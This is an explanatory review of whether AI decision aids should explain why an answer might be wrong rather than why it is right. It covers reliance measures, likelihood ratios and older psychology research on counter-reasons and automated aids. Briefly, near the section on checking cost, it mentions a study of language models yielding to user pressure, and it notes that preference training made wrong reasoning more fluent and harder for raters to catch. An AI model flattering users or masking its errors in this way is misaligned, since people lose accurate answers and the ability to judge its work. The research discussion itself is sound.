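# Should an AI explanation report why it might be wrong rather than why it is right?

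## What the two kinds of explanation are and how their effect is measured

An AI system can accompany its answer with an explanation, such as a few sentences or a set of highlighted passages. A justifying explanation gives reasons why the answer is right, and designers of AI decision tools have mostly built this kind. An error-focused explanation gives reasons why the answer may be wrong, or identifies where or under what conditions it may be wrong. The person using the system then has to accept the answer, reject it or check it further. The practical question is which kind of explanation helps that person make more correct decisions. Trust in the system is a separate matter, because it can rise or fall without the person becoming more accurate.

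### One verdict, explained in several ways

For example, in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI system's verdicts on claims from professional fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without ever producing as much energy as it took to build. The system, a mid-sized language model given two evidence documents, judged this claim "False".

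The justifying explanation for this verdict was roughly that the claim is false because it rests on a misquotation and conflicts with the second document. According to the original passage, a badly placed windmill may never produce as much energy as it took to build, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The second document reports no sign that making a turbine takes more energy than the turbine produces in its working life.

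Another group of participants saw only the verdict and a bare confidence figure, 31%. The figure signals doubt without locating it, and it is easy to misread. Warren and colleagues derived it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible verdicts:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each verdict. Entropy is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest when all verdicts are equally probable. With only two verdicts, the model's top verdict always has a probability of at least 50%, so 31% cannot be the model's probability that "False" is right, though many readers would surely read it that way.

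An uncertainty explanation names the source of the doubt, such as two pieces of evidence that conflict. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) presented the method behind the windmill example in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*. They objected that numbers and hedges ("I'm not sure") leave users unable to resolve the underlying disagreement. Their software picks out the pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that mattered most to the model's answer. It labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated, then prompts the model to explain how the top pairs affect its certainty. For the windmill, the resulting text lists one phrase in the first document that contradicts the claim, which raises certainty in "False", and another that matches the claim, which lowers it. But the matching phrase is a fragment of the same sentence that contradicts the claim. The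 conflict arises partly because the software split that sentence, so a stated reason for doubt can also be mistaken.

Warren and colleagues stopped there, but the same evidence is enough to write the other forms. One form gives a condition under which the answer fails, which here would be that "False" does not hold for a windmill on a bad site. Another, the counter-explanation, gives reasons against the recommended answer or for an alternative. Here it would be that "True" is defensible because the claim is only that a windmill *could* fail to generate as much energy as building it took, and according to the original passage this can happen on bad sites.

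In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write counter-explanations for school science questions and medical cases. In one case, the counter-explanation kept the recommended diagnosis of laryngitis but added that the location of the child's pain might also suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis. They prompted the model to give one or two such reasons even where it assessed the diagnosis as correct.

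A critique states specific flaws in a piece of work, which can be in the reasoning as well as the answer. One critique of the windmill justification is that it refutes a stronger claim than the one at issue. It shows that not *all* windmills fail to pay back, but the claim was about what *a* windmill could do. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) used model-written critiques to help people find flaws in answers. A self-critique is a critique written by the model that produced the work.

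Finally, a two-sided explanation gives evidence for and against one or more possible answers. The quick payback on good sites would go under "False" and the poor sites under "True". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) argues for this form using two imaginary friends. Bluster always announces an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are proposing and then offers evidence on both sides, without giving an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The survey measured only preference, and people can prefer an adviser who doesn't improve their accuracy.

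### What an explanation is for

Whether any of these texts is a good explanation depends on its purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities, each corresponding to a different purpose. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Plausibility is how coherent and convincing people find it. Utility is whether it helps them achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions.

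*A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that transparency was the most common purpose of the explanations in the studies it reviewed. Persuasion is also a recognised purpose, and it can conflict with transparency. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) observes that if the goal is to generate trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) similarly distinguishes descriptive explanations, which stay as close to the model as possible, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the reader. It then raises the question of when such persuasion becomes unethical manipulation.

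An explanation can be persuasive and faithful without helping the reader make a good decision. A reader could find the windmill justification convincing, and it could even list the phrases that influenced the model's answer, yet the reader might still miss the shift from "could" to "always". The condition about poor sites would help that reader even if it had played no part in the model's computation. Persuasion helps when the answer is right but does damage when it is wrong. For someone who must act on the answer, an explanation should therefore be judged by the decision they make, and faithfulness matters to the extent that it improves that decision.

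### The usual experiment

Researchers measure the effect of an explanation with the judge-advisor framework, which predates AI advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In AI studies, the system is the advisor. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this sequence, or a longer version of it, in 20.

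Srinivasan and Thomason's science task is typical. They took multiple-choice questions from school examinations and kept only the correct option and the most plausible wrong one. For each of 30 questions, participants chose an option, saw the AI's choice with a confidence figure, and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI. Participants scored 67% without help. Different groups received different explanations, so the researchers could attribute differences in the final choices to the explanations.

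The standard design records a person's first answer because, if the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one. But Miller lists making people commit to an answer before they see a recommendation as a technique for reducing overreliance, so the standard design may well make people look more careful than they are when an assistant simply gives them an answer.

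The design also fits chatbots poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a long reply can be partly right, that a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, and that influence builds up over many turns, with no single moment when the user accepts the advice. Most of the measures below assume one answer that is either right or wrong.

### The measures

Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both are behaviours. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust, by contrast, is a psychological state, and that people also rely on a system for other reasons, such as saving time. Final accuracy is the share of questions the person gets right after seeing the AI's advice. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, which is harder to achieve than beating the unaided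 person.

Calibration, one of two further measures that apply to stated confidence, is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. Srinivasan and Thomason built a calibrated assistant by drawing a confidence between 50% and 95% for each question and making the answer correct with that probability. Their overconfident assistant displayed confidence drawn the same way but was right less often than that confidence implied.

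Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average level of confidence. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence figure doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A system that reports 60% confidence in every wrong answer and 70% in every right one is poorly calibrated, but a user who learned the pattern could catch every error. Discrimination can also be measured in people's decisions, as the gap between how often they follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones.

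### How overreliance can fall while accuracy stays put

Suppose two groups each answer 100 two-option questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them. One group sees justifications, and the other sees error-focused explanations. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so a group's score is the number of right AI answers it follows plus the number of wrong ones it rejects.

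| | Justifications | Error-focused explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 80 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 15% |
| Final score, of 100 | 76 + 6 = 82 | 68 + 14 = 82 |

Overreliance fell from 70% to 30%, but accuracy stayed the same because the second group avoided eight more of the AI's errors and rejected eight more of its correct answers. The AI's correct answers outnumber its wrong ones four to one, so a 10-point rise in underreliance cancelled a 40-point fall in overreliance. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a similar tradeoff with real participants, where an AI playing devil's advocate lowered overreliance and raised underreliance.

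The second group did get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It followed 85% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, a gap of 55 percentage points, while the first group followed 95% and 70%, a gap of 25. But the second group also became more reluctant in general, following 74 answers where the first group followed 90, and the additional right answers it rejected cancelled the benefit of rejecting more wrong ones. An experimenter who reported only overreliance would call the error-focused explanations a large success. This is a real risk, because of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

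The overall rate of following the AI is also a poor substitute for accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The person's accuracy is 100% if they override only the AI's wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only its right ones.

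The 70% figure itself depends on which cases are counted. Suppose people in the justification group would have got 68 questions right alone: 56 of the 80 that the AI gets right and 12 of the 20 that it gets wrong. On the other 8 of those 20, they made the AI's mistake before seeing its answer and kept it, so only 6 of the 14 wrong answers they "followed" were changes of mind. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the person first disagreed with a wrong AI, which gives 6 of 12, or 50%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides by all initial disagreements, including the 24 where the AI was right, which gives 6 of 36, or 17%. Overreliance rates from different studies are therefore often not comparable. Final accuracy does not have this problem, and on these numbers both groups narrowly achieve complementarity, scoring 82 against 80 for the AI alone and 68 for the people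 alone.

Accuracy has its own weakness because it depends on how often the experimenter lets the AI be wrong. If both groups follow the AI's right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but the AI is right on only 50 of the 100 questions, the justification group scores 62.5 and the error-focused group 77.5. If the AI is right on 90, the justification group scores 88.5 and the error-focused group 83.5. These scores are not forecasts, because people would probably adjust to a better or worse AI. Experimenters often include many errors to have enough to study. Warren and colleagues made half of their AI's verdicts wrong, and Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated assistants were right on 71% and 64% of questions. Frequent errors favour any explanation that makes people more sceptical, so a gain measured this way could shrink or turn into a loss with an AI that is rarely wrong.

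## When a stated reason for doubt carries information

Making people more sceptical of an AI's answers helps only if they doubt mainly the wrong ones. A warning or justification attached to an answer can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often with one kind than the other, or reads differently for each.

### The likelihood ratio

The standard measure of this difference is the likelihood ratio:

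LR = P(message | answer wrong) / P(message | answer right)

Multiplying the odds of error before the message by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose an AI errs on 20 of 100 answers, and a warning appears on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the 80 right ones. The ratio is 75% divided by 10%, or 7.5. The warning raises the odds of error from 1 to 4 to 7.5 to 4, or a 65% chance (15 of the 23 answers with warnings). Without a warning, the chance of error falls from 20% to 6.5% (5 of the other 77 answers).

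If the same caveat appears on all 100 answers, the ratio is 1 and the chance of error stays at 20%. A justification that is equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong also leaves the chance at 20%. An experiment with medical students measured explanations of roughly this kind.

None of this favours error-focused explanations as such. A justification that tends to be visibly weaker when the answer is wrong carries information, unlike a counter-explanation that is equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations appeared even where the model had assessed the answer as correct, so only the strength of the reasons could help a reader, not their presence.

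In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they reworded language models' justifications to sound uncertain. In most settings, hedging every justification helped raters judge the answers at least as much as hedging only those where the model's confidence was lowest, and neither helped much. Hedges can move the ratio only if the model places them mostly on its wrong answers, and whether models can do that has to be tested.

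Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) proved in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed only from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Such an explanation can still help real readers by making the information in the case and prediction easier to extract. To help the ideal reader, it would have to draw on something that reader lacks, such as a search of outside documents.

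### The break-even condition

Even an informative warning can lower accuracy if people respond to it by rejecting too many answers. Let *p* be the fraction of the AI's answers that are right, and suppose again that there are only two options. An explanation raises the rate at which people reject wrong answers by ΔW and the rate at which they reject right answers by ΔR. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)ΔW − pΔR

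which is positive only if

ΔW / ΔR > p / (1 − p)

When the AI is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 4 to 1, which is why a 40-point fall in overreliance and a 10-point rise in underreliance cancelled exactly in the earlier example. When it is right 96% of the time, the threshold is 24 to 1, and a rise in underreliance of less than 2 points would cancel the same 40-point fall in overreliance.

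The threshold also applies to a reader who rejects every answer that carries a warning. This policy is better than accepting everything only if an answer with a warning is more likely wrong than right, which requires the warning's likelihood ratio to exceed p/(1 − p). A ratio of 7.5 is enough when 80% of answers are right (the threshold is 4) but not when 96% are right (the threshold is 24).

Undirected doubt raises the rejection rates for right and wrong answers equally. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, accuracy falls by 2p − 1 for each unit of extra rejection, where p is the share of the AI's answers that are right. A 10-point rise in both rejection rates therefore lowers accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right 60% of the time, 6 points at 80% and 9.2 points at 96%. So if people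 act on a general reminder that the AI can make mistakes, it reduces their accuracy more as models improve.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show that if an AI's accuracy is p, a person who follows less than a fraction 2p − 1 of its answers must end up less accurate than the AI alone. If the AI is right 96% of the time, anyone who overrides more than 8 answers in 100 will do worse than the AI, even if they catch all four errors.

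*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* isolates the loss from failing to tell in which cases to follow the AI. It compares real decision-makers with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often, but in the best cases. General scepticism does not reduce this loss.

### Unequal costs, and checking instead of rejecting

The break-even condition assumes that there are two options and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With more options, someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. If they find the right answer only half the time, the threshold doubles to 8:1 at 80% accuracy and 48:1 at 96%.

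The threshold is often lower when the two kinds of error do unequal damage. Missing a tumour, for instance, can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the threshold becomes p / (k(1 − p)). With an AI that is right 96% of the time and *k* = 10, the threshold is 2.4 to 1. If *k* is above 24, even undirected doubt is worth acting on.

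Being able to check an answer instead of rejecting it probably matters more than either. The table uses the earlier warning, which appears on 75% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and assumes that a check always finds the right answer.

| Per 100 answers | AI right on 80 | AI right on 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a warning | 23 | 12.6 |
| Chance that an answer with a warning is wrong | 65% | 24% |
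| Final score if the person accepts everything | 80 | 96 |
| Final score if they reject every answer with a warning | 87 | 89.4 |
| Final score if they check every answer with a warning | 95 | 99 |

With the better AI, rejecting the answers with warnings loses 6.6 points, while checking them gains 3 points and takes about 13 checks. When those answers are checked, a false warning leads to an unnecessary check instead of the rejection of a right answer.

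Whether to check an answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an uncaught error would do and how much effort the check takes. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to make a check, the reader should check any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Warnings reduce the number of the weaker AI's answers that the reader should check from all 100 to 23, and each of the other 77 has a 6.5% chance of being wrong.

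This reader will still accept five wrong answers. The usual definition counts that as overreliance, even though accepting them was sensible. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to the definition for this reason. They would judge reliance by whether people follow the party more likely to be right, given what they could know at the time.

Real checks take effort and miss errors. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how much effort to spend checking an AI's output. The expected gain from checking is

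(AI's error rate) × (chance of detecting an error) × (net value of redoing the task) − (cost of checking)

The net value of redoing the task depends on the stakes, how likely the worker is to get it right and how much work it takes. More effort detects more errors, with diminishing returns.

The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so people have less reason to check a more accurate AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a small difference in the ability to detect errors can switch a fully rational worker from checking the AI's work to accepting all of it. Workers in their model redo a task only after finding a real error. This rules out false alarms, so the model probably overstates the benefit of checking somewhat. In the model's terms, a warning can help by raising the estimated error rate for a particular answer, or by pointing to where the error might be, so that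 the same effort is more likely to find it.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations don't reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases. The paper suggests instead that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a meal is about as hard as estimating the meal's calories yourself.

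Five studies with 731 participants in total tested this with mazes. Participants had to find the true exit among four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully would find the error.

In small and medium mazes (10×10 and 25×25), the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50×50), where solving the maze is slow and tracing the route is comparatively quick, it reduced overreliance. Accuracy also rose in an exploratory analysis, so people were not just rejecting more of the AI's answers regardless of whether they were correct.

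Other participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), and their overreliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone. The directions describe the same path as the highlighted line, so a patient reader could catch every error with either. Their likelihood ratios are the same in principle, but they differ in how much work they take to use. Overreliance also fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent. In the final study, participants gave up more pay for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

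An error-focused version of the highlighted route turned the rest of the line blue if the AI's route crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version. More importantly, the researchers knew the solutions and made the line turn blue only when the AI was wrong, which no real system could guarantee. The result is good evidence that people will use an obvious, perfectly placed warning, but it doesn't show whether an AI could produce one.

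The blue line made checking easy because it reduced the search to one spot. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models yield to pressure from users, treats the effort of verification as a property of the particular claim rather than of the task. A reader can expose a wrong fact by looking it up, and a wrong solution to a linear system by substituting it into one equation. For a logic puzzle, the measure of effort is roughly the smallest number of clues that cannot all hold if the proposed answer is true. An error-focused explanation that names those clues saves the reader from having to find them.

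Quoting the sentence about good and bad windmill sites also makes checking easy, because a reader can compare it with the word "could" in the claim within seconds. A confidence figure alone leaves the reader to do all the searching. The counter-explanation in the laryngitis case falls between the two, because it names a symptom to reconsider, but the reader needs medical knowledge to weigh that symptom. Some questions have no answer to check against, so no explanation will make them easy to check.

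Zhu and colleagues generated explanations of this kind automatically. For maths problems, a model compared one solution with several alternatives and rewrote the justification to flag where they disagreed. This made raters better at telling right answers from wrong ones, mostly by helping them catch the wrong ones. On factual questions the same method had no consistent benefit, and raters improved consistently only when a stronger model checked each claim and flagged the doubtful ones. The gains were modest, between about 0.02 and 0.09 on a scale where accepting every answer scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The raters were language models, so these results bear more on whether the flags carry information than on whether a busy person would use them.

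### Whether a justification already exposes its errors

A defender of justifying explanations can reply that readers can check a justification. A mathematical proof only gives reasons why a theorem is true, but a reader can catch a false proof by finding the step that doesn't follow. The plain highlighted route was a justification too, and it helped people catch the AI's errors in large mazes.

Fok and Weld accept this for some tasks. They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that may take an extremely long time to find but is quick to check. Their review covers 29 combinations of study and task. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, teams of people and AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the others the teams did not, and in the remaining three they outperformed both even without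 explanations. This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results had come out, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

Most justifications differ from proofs in that their reasons can all be true even when the answer is wrong. A proof of a false claim must contain a bad step. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that labels a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects, but ends by calling the film terrible. An answer can also be right when its explanation is faulty. A reader who spots the fault may then reject the answer, and one who doesn't reject it must still solve the problem from scratch.

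A valid justification can also fail to settle the question. If the task is to find the *nearest* exit from a maze, a correct route to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to every exit, which amounts to a two-sided explanation.

The evidence from mathematics is mixed, even though mathematics should be the best case for the reply. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates to judge a language model's answers to competition-style problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. With so few students, the small drop may well be noise, and they were evidently able to do much of the checking themselves. The accuracy of language-model raters that had to respond immediately rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the reasoning, so justifications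 can help a checker who would otherwise struggle.

Training may reduce this benefit. Zhu and colleagues followed one small model through its training and looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. When raters could see the reasoning, they caught 71.7% of these errors before preference optimisation, which trains a model towards responses that people or other models prefer, and 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to more fluent writing. Errors from more accurate models also tended to be harder to catch, but this could be because stronger models get the easy problems right and their remaining errors are on hard ones.

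Presentation can make a justification easier to check without changing its content. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 people looked for errors in worked solutions to school maths problems. The error detection rate was 73.5% with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the steps, and people using the diagram were about seven seconds faster per problem. But 450 of the 500 solutions in the pool contained a planted error, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often people would wrongly reject a sound solution.

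So the reply works where an error has to leave a visible trace in the justification. An error-focused explanation then points to that trace, as the blue line did, and mainly saves the reader effort. But a wrong answer can also rest on reasons that are true but selective. Checking those reasons will not expose the error, so the reader needs the evidence that the justification omits, such as the last line of the film review.

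## Experiments on human judgement and decision aids before language models

People also leave out evidence when they judge how sure they are of an answer, mostly thinking of reasons that favour it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether making people think of opposing reasons improves their judgement. Automation researchers later studied what happens when people learn why a machine might fail. Most of these experiments measured confidence, bias or trust, and only some measured how often people were right.

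### Listing reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 volunteers two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers first answered a set of questions as usual and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that each answer was right. For the next ten questions, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option before choosing, and rated each reason's strength.

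In a second, simpler experiment, 200 new volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each. The table compares each group's answers with those it gave earlier without writing reasons. Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the percentage of right answers.

| Reasons written | Right answers, before → with reasons | Overconfidence, before → with reasons |
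|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 9.1 → 2.8 points |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 9.8 → 9.4 points |
| One contradicting reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 7.4 → 5.2 points |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 6.7 → 5.7 points |

The full listing brought calibration to one of the best levels the researchers had ever observed. Nearly two-thirds of the drop in overconfidence came from more correct answers and the rest from lower confidence, although the increase in correct answers could have been due to chance. Practice could also have helped, because everyone answered the ordinary questions first, but the second experiment showed no sign that people improved just by answering more questions.

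Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people already had such reasons in mind. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration by more than chance would easily explain, but the effect was much smaller than in the first experiment. People also gave more correct answers and were less overconfident, but neither change was statistically significant on its own.

People who wrote one reason of each kind showed no reliable improvement, which surprised the researchers. They noticed that the contradicting reasons in this group were often just qualifications of the supporting ones. The result is only weak evidence against two-sided explanations. This group's calibration score (the average squared gap between stated confidence and actual success, where lower is better) improved by 0.006, exactly as much as the score of the group that wrote only a contradicting reason,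 but from a better starting point. A follow-up group of 44 people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, didn't improve either.

The strength ratings raise a more serious doubt about whether counter-reasons help people spot errors. In the first experiment, people were more confident when they had a strong reason for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66), but their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it (correlations of 0.00 and −0.02). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to list contradicting reasons lowered people's confidence in general, while supporting reasons still determined which answers they felt surest about. If so, listing contradicting reasons would make overconfident people better calibrated without showing them which of their answers are wrong. Their confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat better after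 the full listing, but that gain could have been due to chance.

*Categorical Confidence* (1983), a report from Decision Research, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, raises a similar doubt about the few procedures that had reduced overconfidence, including asking for contradicting reasons. They may have worked because people took them as a hint to lower their stated confidence. People who take the hint will look better calibrated on any test where they start out overconfident, but would look worse on one where they start out underconfident.

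The benefit also failed to appear in a study outside the laboratory. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers stated their goals for real cases and how confident they were of achieving them. Those who also had to generate reasons why they might fall short were no better calibrated than the others. This isn't a direct replication, since forecasting a case differs from answering a quiz in many ways, but it is closer to the decisions people make at work.

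### Explaining a possibility makes it seem more likely

Reasons in favour of a possibility can change belief even when they contain no new evidence. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by Koehler, finds that people in experiments became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. Koehler proposes that to explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits what they know. Any task that makes them do this should raise their confidence, whether or not the hypothesis is right.

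This effect appears to conflict with Koriat and colleagues' finding that a supporting reason had no effect. A likely explanation is that their volunteers had chosen the answer themselves and had probably already thought through why it might be right. In the experiments that Koehler reviewed, the experimenter often picked the possibility for the participants. Someone who receives an answer from an AI is in a similar position to those participants, since they may never have considered that answer.

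If assuming one possibility causes the bias, assuming another should reduce it. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments with about 150 participants. One was about how people weigh new evidence on a social issue they already have views on, and the other about how they test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, and others got materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This makes it harder to argue that people were only complying with a hint, because the instruction to be unbiased is a much stronger hint.

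Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining any plausible second outcome, not just the exact opposite of the first, was enough to correct the inflated belief in the first. Implausible alternatives had no such effect, so a token objection may do nothing.

In most of this work people were correcting their own ideas. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, studied experts responding to someone else's suggestion, which is closer to receiving advice from an AI. They were testing anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just heard to pull their own estimate towards it. Car experts estimated the value of a used car after hearing another person's figure, and those who first listed arguments against that figure moved less far towards it. But moving less towards a figure improves accuracy only if the figure is bad, and the same exercise would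 presumably have made the experts resist a good one too.

### When asking for more counter-reasons backfires

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that listing many counter-reasons helped less than listing a few. The study examined hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won and then listed ways the other side could have won.

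In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who didn't know the result of the war gave the side in question a 48% chance of winning. Those who knew it had won said they would have given it 58%. That figure was 54% among students who had listed two ways the war could have gone otherwise, and 68% among those asked to list ten. This last group wrote almost nine on average, far more than anyone else, yet they were the most convinced that the outcome had been likely.

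Sanna and colleagues' explanation is that people judge by how hard the task feels as well as by what they write. Someone who struggles to think of a ninth reason concludes that there can't be many good ones. In an earlier experiment they cite, people rated themselves as *less* assertive after recalling twelve examples of their assertive behaviour than after recalling six. In the war experiment, the harder students found the listing, the more likely they thought the outcome had been (a correlation of 0.78).

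Two follow-ups support this account. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended differently. Asking for 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty of listing them to their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* also increased the bias by having people contract their brow muscles, which feels like effort, while they thought about alternatives. It also found that people who listed many reasons for the actual outcome came to think that outcome less likely.

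This evidence is weaker than three papers with the same result would usually provide, because the first paper's samples were small (56 and 79 students) and Sanna and Schwarz worked on all three. Sanna left the University of Michigan in 2012 amid questions about the data in some of his later papers, and journals retracted several of them. A successful replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another study from the same group. Even taken at face value, the first paper shows harm from asking for ten reasons but no clear benefit from asking for two, since the difference between 54% and 58% could easily be due to chance.

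### Devil's advocates and critiquing systems

Organisations have long used devil's advocacy, a social version of considering the opposite in which one member of a group has the job of arguing against the plan the group favours. *Known Unknowns* (2015), a study of what determines people's confidence, lists both devil's advocacy and Koriat and colleagues' method as techniques that tend to improve calibration.

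Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), pooled laboratory experiments and found that people made better decisions when they received an expert's recommendation with a devil's advocate's critique than when they received the recommendation alone. Results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also argues for a full counter-plan. In several of these experiments, participants worked alone and read a written critique. These are the closest tests of error-focused explanations in the older literature, and the result is encouraging.

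But a devil's advocate argues against every plan, good or bad, so only the quality of the objection can help people judge the plan. The same is true of counter-explanations that a language model writes on demand. The AI devil's advocate mentioned earlier lowered overreliance but raised underreliance, possibly because people couldn't judge the quality of its objections.

Expert critiquing systems avoid this problem. These programs monitor a person's work on a problem and comment on the person's solution without proposing their own. Guerlain and colleagues tested one in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). Its users were medical technologists identifying antibodies in a patient's blood, which a blood bank must do before it can find compatible blood for a transfusion. The technologist compares the patient's reactions with a panel of test cells and rules out antibodies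 one by one. The program interrupted when the technologist ruled one out incorrectly or skipped a required step. Technologists who received these comments made significantly fewer wrong identifications than others who used the same software with the critiquing turned off.

Two features of this design probably account for much of its success. The program commented only when it detected a fault, so a comment was much more likely when the work contained a mistake than when it was sound (a likelihood ratio well above 1). The technologist had also just worked through the case, so could see at once what the comment referred to.

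The drawback of the second feature is that the person has to do the whole task, so the program can prevent errors but can't save much work. When a language model drafts the answer, the person becomes the critic, and they may know far less about the case than the technologist did. Critiques of AI output are meant to make up for some of that missing knowledge.

### Knowing why an aid might err

The experiments so far give some support to the idea that reasons for doubt make people more careful, but the best-known experiments on automated aids found nearly the opposite.

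*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes a task in which students used an aid called a "contrast detector". They saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, each for about three-quarters of a second. About half of the slides contained a soldier in camouflage. After each slide, the detector showed a red circle and the word "present" or a green circle and the word "absent", and the student decided whether there had been a soldier.

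Students expected their aid to be highly accurate even after the researchers told them it was imperfect. When asked how many errors it would make on 200 slides, they predicted about 14 on average, which means they expected it to be right 93% of the time. Students who expected help from another person predicted about 46 errors.

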